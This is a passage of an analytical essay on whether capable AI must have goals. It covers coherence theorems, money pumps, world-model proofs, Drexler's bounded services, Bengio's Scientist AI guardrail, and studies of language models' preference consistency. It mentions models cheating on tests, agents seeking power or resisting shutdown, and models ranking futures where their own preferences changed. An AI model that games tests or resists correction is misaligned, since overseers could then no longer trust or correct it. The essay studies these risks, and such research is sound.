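Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. His example is Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will try to cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the appointment. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

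For software, the boundary between a future self and somebody else is unclear, because a program can copy itself or exchange memories with other programs. Petersen, following a suggestion of Bostrom's, thinks a shared goal unites the different versions of a program. He extends this backwards to the people who designed the machine, since its goal came from them. To learn exactly what its goal is, the machine would ask why they wanted paperclips, and would conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are also connected with other people's, so the machine would look for goals that cohere with everyone's. Petersen thinks this may simply be what ethical reasoning is.

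The step from learning about the designers' goals to sharing them is doubtful. A woman may understand why her parents wanted her to become a doctor and still become a painter. Petersen could reply that she already has goals, whereas the machine is still finding out what its goal is and needs all the evidence it can get. But the machine will treat its designers' intentions as evidence only if something in its design leads it to do so. Coherence alone won't lead it to, because a machine could also become coherent by disregarding everyone's goals but its own. Petersen mentions a similar objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering.

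The argument also does not cover goals simple enough to specify completely. If a programmer could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing left to learn about its goal. Petersen suspects that a goal this simple could not support a superintelligence, but admits that if it could, we would still be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. A chain of six independent steps, each with a plausible 82% probability, would have about the same joint probability (0.82^6).

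### Four different conclusions

These arguments support different conclusions, although they are often taken together as reasons not to fear a goal-directed superintelligence. A machine could become less brittle, less literal, less goal-directed or more benevolent, and none of these changes guarantees another. A skilled con artist copes well with surprises and understands exactly what her victims mean, yet she pursues their money single-mindedly. A devoted nurse may be just as single-minded in caring for her patients, and an idle heir may have no strong goals and help no one.

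| | Less brittle | Less literal | Less goal-directed | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Yes, if errors are mostly independent | Yes, if motives draw on all the machine's knowledge | Less tied to one explicit goal | Only if the constraints favour people |
| Goertzel | Not the main issue | Probably | Less loyal to particular goals, but perhaps a steady pursuit of power | Uncertain |
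| Weinbaum and Veitas | Better at adapting | Yes | Goals can change while they form | Does not follow |
| Petersen | Not the main issue | Yes, for goals it has to learn | No | About 30% by his own estimate |

Petersen's ethical machine would be strongly goal-directed, because it would work hard to satisfy everyone's goals as far as they cohere. Any superintelligence that reliably protected people would be too. So people who hope that intelligence will make machines kind have a quite different outcome in mind from people who expect it to leave machines without firm goals.

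### How far language models bear Loosemore out

Today's most general systems, language models, are much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to the logical AI he criticised. A language model's knowledge is spread across its weights, its individual units often have no clear meaning, and nobody writes a utility function into it. It also responds to many features of a request at once. Unlike a swarm, whose elements adjust to one another until they settle, a typical language model passes numbers through its layers in a fixed order to produce each fragment of text.

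Loosemore's view of literalness has held up fairly well. If you ask a current language model how to make everyone happy, it is unlikely to recommend compulsory dopamine drips, and it can explain what would be wrong with them. Language models also weaken the argument that a system must be given its goal before it understands what people mean. They learn a great deal about what people mean during pre-training, before developers train them to follow instructions. Developers can then use the model's existing concept of human intentions instead of defining one in code.

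They still have to make the model act on that concept. A model that can explain why a plan is wrong may still not care that it is, and some models have cheated on tests whose purpose they could probably have explained. The score used in reinforcement learning may also be much cruder than the model's understanding, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, and a distributed network could still adopt a high score as its goal.

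KataGo shows that a distributed network can pursue a fixed goal. Nobody wrote out its knowledge of Go as a list of statements, and it weighs many features of a position at once. It still chooses its moves to win, and as its understanding of the game improved, it kept that goal and got better at achieving it.

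## Whether great capability requires goals

KataGo plays to win because its developers trained it on the results of games. They could instead have trained a network to predict the moves of strong players, and it might also have played well. KataGo's goal may therefore reflect its developers' choices rather than anything that skill at Go requires. If great capability does require goals, any superintelligence will have them; otherwise, whether it has them will depend largely on how people decide to train it.

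### The money pump

The best-known argument that capable agents must have consistent goals is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be made to lose money. Imagine an agent that prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, and will pay a dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has the item it started with and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

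Omohundro had such losses in mind when he predicted that self-improving machines would remove their own inconsistencies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), reconstructs the general argument as follows. An agent that we cannot describe as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies, so we will be able to describe them that way. People who use this argument often add that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown.

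The mathematics behind the argument is usually a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
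- Independence: if the agent prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers an even chance of tea or juice to an even chance of coffee or juice.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to a certainty of Y, and prefers a certainty of Y to some other gamble between them.

An agent's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find the utilities, we can give X a utility of 1 and Z a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Z, Y has a utility of 0.7.

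The agent in the money pump violates transitivity, so no utility function fits its preferences among the three items. But the theorem itself is not about losses. Thornley points out that using it to make predictions about advanced AI requires a separate money-pump argument for each condition, and that these arguments need assumptions about how the agent chooses. Other theorems that people cite do not remove the need for these arguments. Some concern only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that lose for no benefit, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

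### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that describing a superintelligence as a maximiser of expected utility would tell us almost nothing about it. A robot that only twitches maximises utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to every other sequence. We can choose a utility function like this for any behaviour. Yet the robot has no goal in the ordinary sense, and no reason to gather resources or prevent anyone from switching it off.

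This works because the utility function applies to whole histories rather than to the situations they lead to. Even the agent in the money pump maximises some utility function if it values trading in a circle. The three dollars are a pointless loss only if the agent cares about what it has at the end, and none of the four conditions requires this.

Shah also considers a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. Most of the theorem's conditions would not apply there, leaving little more than transitivity, which means that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It would be very surprising if we could deduce from this alone that the AI would take over the world.

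Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may discourage a behaviour without ruling it out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, but that an agent already somewhat goal-directed is under some pressure to become more so. For example, an agent that mostly tries to make money but occasionally trades in circles could notice its losses and stop.

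Other defenders of the argument appeal to training. Reinforcement learning that scores results would give low scores to an agent that traded in circles, so training would soon remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to care about outcomes, but it depends on developers choosing to score outcomes, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Shah accepts arguments of this kind and objects only to the claim that the mathematics alone is enough.

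The researcher Alex Turner has shown that if we assign rewards at random to the states of a simplified world, then for most assignments the best strategy for a far-sighted agent is to keep many options open, which often means acquiring power. Some rewards make twitching the best strategy, but they are unusual. Developers do not choose rewards at random, however, so we can't infer directly from this result how likely a real system is to seek power.

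Pressure towards coherence also need not make an agent coherent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its valuations of oranges and pears conflict, and lowers its valuation of oranges to match pears. But it now prefers bananas to oranges, so its preferences still form a circle. Grace guesses that such failures are less common than successful repairs, but is not sure. She notes that the strength of the pressure is an empirical matter, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are.

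### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2013) notes that incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life. It argues for revising orthodox decision theory, which treats people who have them as irrational and gives them no advice.

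A trader might seem able to exploit such an agent. Say the agent has the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album in exchange for both. The agent might accept, since it does not prefer what it has to the album. The trader then offers only the egg in exchange for the album. If the agent accepts again, it will have lost a dollar for nothing.

But its preferences did not force it to make either trade. Thornley suggests that the agent could follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it would then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. He proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices.

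The policy can fail if the agent doesn't know in advance what it will be offered. If a fire destroyed the album and somebody then offered the agent the egg alone, the policy would forbid both accepting the egg and leaving with nothing, because both are worse than the egg with the dollar. Thornley would attribute such cases to the agent's ignorance rather than to a defect in its preferences. That is a fair point about rationality, but a real superintelligence would not know every future offer either.

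The gap in the argument for completeness also affects the arguments for the other three conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Some of Thornley's critics respond that agents with incomplete preferences would tend to commit themselves in ways that complete them. His policy has this effect to a small extent, because an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will act as if it preferred the album to the egg alone. But its choice depends on which offers it has already refused, so an agent with the same preferences and a different past might choose the egg.

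An agent with incomplete preferences can still be strongly goal-directed. A woman who cannot rank her research against her children may devote herself tirelessly to both. If Thornley is right, advanced agents need not maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses, but they may still have goals and pursue them very effectively.

### Pseudo-agents

No physical machine could fully maximise expected utility in a complicated world, because the calculations would be too long. Grace therefore uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without being utility maximisers, and she thinks people are pseudo-agents at best. She describes a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. A more sophisticated thermostat might also control the windows. The system at the far end keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and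 building a mining empire.

Many useful machines might stay well short of that extreme. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if your body is in the hallway, move north". It reliably makes the house tidier but does not look for new ways to do so. None of its rules leads it to think about improving itself, so it is under no pressure to become more coherent.

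This robot shows that a machine can be useful without being much like a utility maximiser. We learn less from it about a superintelligence, because the robot would probably be as brittle as MYCIN. Grace herself would not expect it to reach its goal reliably in new circumstances, but a superintelligence would have to do well at tasks that nobody had foreseen. A pseudo-agent could do well at such tasks, as people sometimes do, but probably not with a fixed list of responses.

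### Competence and models of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model consists of estimates of the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to each possible next situation. The agent's choices will contain this information even if its designers never built such a model into it.

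The theorem is about agents that receive a goal and then choose actions. A goal may be a series of steps, or a choice between several series. For example, a maintenance robot may be told to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest series. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

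The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a machine starts when the robot presses a button. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm and then press the button 100 times, succeeding if the machine starts no more than k times. Or it can raise its right arm and press 100 times, succeeding if the machine starts more than k times. A competent robot will raise its right arm when k is low and its left arm when k is high. If it switches at about k = 70, we can infer that the machine starts about 70% of the time. We could reconstruct the robot's whole environment by repeating this for every action and situation.

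If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, this limit is 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, though it may know little about rare events. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve only immediate results need not have a world model, even if it achieves them perfectly, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work.

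The theorem does not assume that the agent's preferences are consistent, so Thornley's objection does not affect it. It does assume that the world has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. The original version also assumes that the agent sees the complete situation and never chooses at random, neither of which is true of most language models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. Agents that choose at random must still learn about their environment, although the model we can recover from them is less accurate, and the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

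It would be a mistake to conclude that any system with a world model has goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two more familiar kinds of inference:

| What we start with | What we can work out | Name |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Behaviour | Planning |
| World model and behaviour | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Behaviour and goal | World model | Richens and colleagues' theorem |

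A world model does not by itself have a goal or produce behaviour. A flood simulation can predict what will happen if engineers open a dam, but it has no preference about whether they do. The goals in the theorem come from whoever instructs the agent, so the proof does not show that a capable agent must have a lasting goal of its own.

The step from a knowledgeable system to an agent could be short, because once a system can predict the results of actions, developers can turn it into a planner by adding a goal and a procedure that searches for actions likely to achieve that goal.

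### Why people build agents

Even if a superintelligence could exist without goals, people might prefer to build one that has them. Shah's economic argument is that people want AI to help them achieve their own goals. They could use AI only for advice and make the decisions themselves, but if the AI is much more intelligent than they are, they will probably do better by delegating most decisions to it.

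Another advantage of goal-directed systems is that they can find solutions nobody has thought of. A system that imitates experts can learn their methods, but one that searches for whatever works may find better ones. Shah's example is move 37 in a match played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Human players had not expected the move. Searching for whatever works can also produce unwelcome solutions. In one experiment with evolving game-playing programs, a program learned to create a board so large that its opponents crashed.

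Shah thinks these advantages are real but may be achievable in other ways. A person might give an AI a new task each morning, and the AI would plan only until the evening, though he warns that such powerful planning would probably be unsafe even over one day. An AI could also learn to reason as people do, but for much longer than any person could. A critic replied that to imitate a goal-directed person in new situations, the AI would have to make the same kinds of calculation as she does, and so would become goal-directed itself. Shah answers that the AI might still be following her goals, and would change course when she did.

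Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a more direct route to goal-directed systems. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result. An agent that never corrects its errors succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, it succeeds 90% of the time (0.999^100). Training that rewards only the final result will strongly favour the agent that keeps checking its progress and returns to its objective after a setback, even if nobody intended to train persistence.

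This kind of goal-directedness may end with the task. Developers usually divide reinforcement learning into episodes, each with its own score, and an agent gains nothing in one episode by preparing for the next. But the training does not necessarily remove longer-term aims, because an agent that did its tasks well for the sake of a further goal would score as highly as one that cared only about the tasks.

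Shah originally doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning could produce an agent able to do something like run a company, because the agent would have to practise the whole job of chief executive many times, which would take far too long. He later decided the approach was more likely to produce very capable AI than he had thought, so he became more inclined to expect such AI to be goal-directed. But he still thought it unclear whether reinforcement learning leads to goal-directed systems.

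### Bounded services and a Scientist AI

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence need not be an agent. He expects AI to develop into a broad collection of services, each performing certain tasks. One service might translate documents and another design engines, while others would develop new services. Together they could do everything people expect from a superintelligence, including speeding up AI research. Agents would be one "class of service-providing products" rather than the source of progress.

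Each service could have a limited objective, and the collection need not maximise any utility function. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a highly intelligent system can have limited goals, and some goals give it no reason to seek power. Bostrom's example of an agent that wants only 32 paperclips shows that a modest goal may not limit a system enough. But Drexler also proposes restricting each service's information and resources, so an engine-design service might have no way to acquire a factory.

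Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues propose another alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be non-agentic by design. It would help researchers advance science, including AI safety, and could serve as a guardrail against agents that others build. For example, a harness might query it for the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. The theorem about world models gives no reason to think such a system is impossible, because a system can predict the consequences of an action without seeking any of them.

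Agents may nevertheless outcompete both Drexler's services and a Scientist AI, because they can act faster than a person who has to read advice and decide what to do. The main reason to involve a person is that she may understand a plan and reject it. Some of Shah's critics overlook this when they make the stronger claim that involving her achieves little. They argue that if she carries out a plan she cannot understand, she is merely an extension of the AI, and that if she understands and approves the plan, she might as well let the AI carry it out.

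The time human involvement adds depends on how much a person has to check. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions on a job, and each takes two minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take nearly seven hours, and a company would be tempted to stop. If only five of the actions are irreversible, reviewing those would take ten minutes. Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions over to AI, and that people can guide and monitor AI research without slowing down its central work. He is more cautious about applications that act in the world. He also acknowledges that advanced services could make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

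Grace argues that customers would not want the most goal-directed system available. If a powerful utility maximiser with a slightly wrong goal is disastrous, a weaker one will probably cause its owner smaller problems of the same kind. Similarly, employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects customers to choose a level of agency that gets them most of what they want without too many side effects. Because some side effects would harm other people, this level would probably still be too high for society as a whole.

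In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which most demand was for systems that turn one kind of thing into another, such as a description into a picture. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were increasingly focused on generalist agents that could plan and act by themselves. This is fairly strong evidence that people will build agents when they can, but weaker evidence that they will build anything like a utility maximiser, since a customer who wants a job finished may have no use for an agent that keeps pursuing the same objective afterwards.

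### What capability requires and what developers add

A system that succeeds at long, unpredictable tasks probably needs something like a goal during each task. It has to keep track of the intended result, notice when things go wrong and find another way to reach it. A person and a non-agentic adviser could share some of this work, but the combination would still need to be goal-directed. Many other valuable tasks, such as forecasting the weather or checking a proof, may not require the system to pursue any outcome in the world.

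Capability does not obviously require a system to keep its goal after a task ends, to act without permission or to prevent people from switching it off. Developers may add some of these properties deliberately. A company that wanted an agent to run a business for ten years might give it a permanent memory and train it to increase long-term profit. It could also use an equally knowledgeable system just to answer its managers' questions. The agent would be more likely than the question-answering system to develop lasting goals, because the company had given it a job that rewarded them.

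An agent that practised thousands of different tasks might come to seek resources that are useful in most of them, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers cannot use the theorems about coherence and world models to work out how often training produces such goals, so they have to look for the goals in trained systems.

Developers have far more control over goals they add than over goals that capability requires. If every superintelligence must have lasting goals, people who want to avoid the risk have to get those goals right or not build one. If lasting goals come mostly from particular jobs and training methods, developers could avoid those methods, and governments could restrict them. They would struggle to keep this up if agents with lasting goals were much more profitable, even if those agents were no more intelligent.

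## Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

If training gives models goals that nobody chose, an early sign might be preference coherence, meaning a model's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to develop such a ranking, because inconsistent agents can lose resources without gaining anything. Language models do not redesign themselves this way, but researchers can test whether more capable models are more consistent.

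### Choices between sentences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told them to answer only with the letter of the one they preferred. They tested 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. They generally asked each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders.

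The researchers then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Since a model's answers can vary, they gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.7, the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time.

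The researchers could have fitted some utilities to almost any set of answers, so they tested the utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting. On those pairs, the utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility.

The researchers also tested transitivity, which a model violates if its preferences form a circle, such as preferring a horse to a kayak, a kayak to $10 and $10 to a horse. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate of circular preferences was below 1%.

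The format has no option for preferring neither outcome. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it picked option A whichever outcome was listed as A. It reliably chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by always picking the same letter, and they count such answers as a 50% preference for each outcome. But an agent with one of Thornley's preferential gaps could give the same answers. Adding $10 to the $3,000 would help to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

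### Better and worse versions

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new statements. They took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. Each model then chose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair.

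For example, a model might choose between a bicycle and each of seven kayaks, ranked from leaky to superb. A consistent model should choose the kayak at least as often each time the kayak improves, so the seven percentages pass the test only if they never fall. The table shows the share of such series that passed for the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning (intermediate steps written out before the answer).

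| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

When asked to choose between two versions of the same statement, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures did not come from confusion about which version was better.

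### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

Most sets of three outcomes drawn from a varied list are easy to rank. A model is unlikely to have circular preferences among an asteroid strike, a kayak and $500,000. The ladders contain much closer comparisons. A model might prefer the superb kayak to the ordinary one and the ordinary one to the bicycle, yet prefer the bicycle to the superb kayak. These preferences are circular, but a random set of three will seldom contain two versions of the same thing and a close rival.

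The ladder test also counts lapses other than circular preferences. If a model chooses the ordinary kayak over the bicycle 90% of the time but the superb kayak over the bicycle only 80% of the time, the series fails. A test of transitivity would miss this lapse because the model still prefers both kayaks to the bicycle. The accuracy test from Mazeika and colleagues would miss it too, since it checks only which outcome in each pair the model chooses more often.

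A series fails if there is a fall at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a fall, 74% of series would pass (0.95^6), which is about the score of GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, which corresponds to a chance of about 8.5% per step. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it gets four choices in ten wrong.

However, a series also passes if the answers in it never change. For example, a model that would always rather save a life than receive any kayak is perfectly consistent, but its answers don't show how it ranks kayaks. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of series, but only 58.0% of its series showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% must have passed without one.

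Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. Their results show that a utility function can fit a model's choices well and still miss many local inconsistencies, but not that the choices are arbitrary. In about 95% of ladders, knowing which version a model was considering significantly improved predictions of choices the researchers had held back.

### Size and reasoning

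The two studies' findings on scale seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with scale, but in the study by Ajayi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Ministral-3B, a very small model, scored 58.2% without reasoning, almost the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

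Both results could be right if consistency rises quickly among weak models and then levels off. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 93.6% for Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest open model in the group. Forced choices between assorted outcomes may have become so easy that they no longer separate small models from large ones.

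Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning had a bigger effect than size: Nano with reasoning scored higher than either larger model without it. Reasoning had only a small effect in Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it. Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on statements about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom, though these categories contained just four and three ladders. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would make them least consistent on the questions that divide people most.

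### Wording, order and setting

Mazeika and colleagues translated and rephrased their questions, introduced typing errors and changed the labels of the options. They also inserted the questions into long records of unrelated software work. None of this changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much.

Questions with more than two options give less stable results. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that six models made substantially different choices when the researchers changed the order of the options, while paraphrasing made little difference. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on collections of opinions and then measured their agreement with statements on a labelled scale. When they reversed the order of the answers but left the labels in place, the measured effect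 of the training usually reversed too. The models seem to have learned to favour certain labels rather than certain opinions. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, reduces this problem for questions with two options.

A change of task matters more than a change of wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The rankings of 50 outcomes stayed very similar across these settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another also changed, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

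Some of these changes affected outcomes that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death if that death was in any of six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. Of the five models, it was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the models' preferences had changed or only their guesses about what a user would expect in such a text. A person who writes both school essays and Reddit posts might show a similar difference.

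### Whether models act on their preferences

A consistent ranking is more worrying if a model acts on it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the test only measured what the models said they would do.

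Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for an outcome they prefer. They asked seven models to write essays, summarize grant proposals, report on technical incidents and translate from Chinese. Each task was a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking of outcomes. Other models judged the two entries without knowing what the prompt had promised.

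Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The models were capable of better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well. Consequences did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome attached.

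This is good evidence that a high utility does not automatically motivate a model to work harder, but weaker evidence that the preferences have no effect on behaviour. A professional translator may care which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for all, and developers may have trained models to be similarly even-handed. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The seven models did not include the most capable ones of the time.

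Preferences may influence what a model chooses to do more than how well it does it. Zhou and Ackerman report that a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and all twenty had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks.

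Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from choices rather than from what people say. Research on language models uses the word more loosely. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies it to choices in detailed scenarios, where the model doesn't face the consequences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) links the growing use of such scenarios to evidence that stated preferences often diverge from behaviour. Games offer a somewhat stricter test. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of several games, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, which is the part most relevant to whether a model seeks money for itself.

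### Ranking outcomes and pursuing them

A system can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing any of them, just as a film critic could rank 500 films without trying to get any of them made. To pursue an outcome, a system also has to notice when it can bring that outcome about and choose its actions for that reason. Forced choices between sentences test only the ranking. The ranking still matters when people ask a model to make a decision, such as which patients to treat first, because the model could apply it without having any aim of its own.

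Greater consistency also only weakly supports Omohundro's explanation, since nobody had exploited the models' inconsistencies or trained them on the resulting losses. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, and suggest that overlapping training text is a major cause. Larger models may simply know better how people generally rank money, kayaks and asteroid strikes. This is probably not the whole explanation, because few people would endorse some of the fitted preferences. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

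The result closest to Bostrom's and Omohundro's prediction about goal protection comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who presented models with futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more inclined to rank these futures low when the original preference was strong. An agent that wanted to protect its goals would presumably do the same, but so might a model that had read many stories about such agents. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. To show that, researchers would have to give a model the chance to prevent such a change and see whether it did so even when this interfered with its assigned task.

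## Whether the errors of more capable models are systematic or random

A model that ranks outcomes consistently could still fail erratically when it tries to bring one about. People who fear a superintelligence with a wrong goal expect its failures to be systematic. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein challenged this expectation with the "hot mess theory of intelligence", his name for the idea that more intelligent agents, most obviously people, tend to behave less coherently.

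### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. He did not tell any of them his hypothesis. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both listed and ranked entries.

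He put the question about coherence in three ways: how well one can explain the entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed utility function, how well its behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

Among living things, institutions and machine learning models alike, the survey entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Respondents considered machine learning models far less coherent than living things of similar intelligence. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment whose results are suggestive rather than definitive.

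One objection is that the question conflates simple goals with a lack of internal conflict. A woman who wants a career, a garden and three children has more complicated goals than a thermostat, but those goals need not conflict. A man who keeps joining a gym and cancelling a week later is working against himself, even if fitness is all he wants. A commenter in a forum discussion of the survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, imagines an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will never pull the lever, even when it needs water, but it may still seem more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe.

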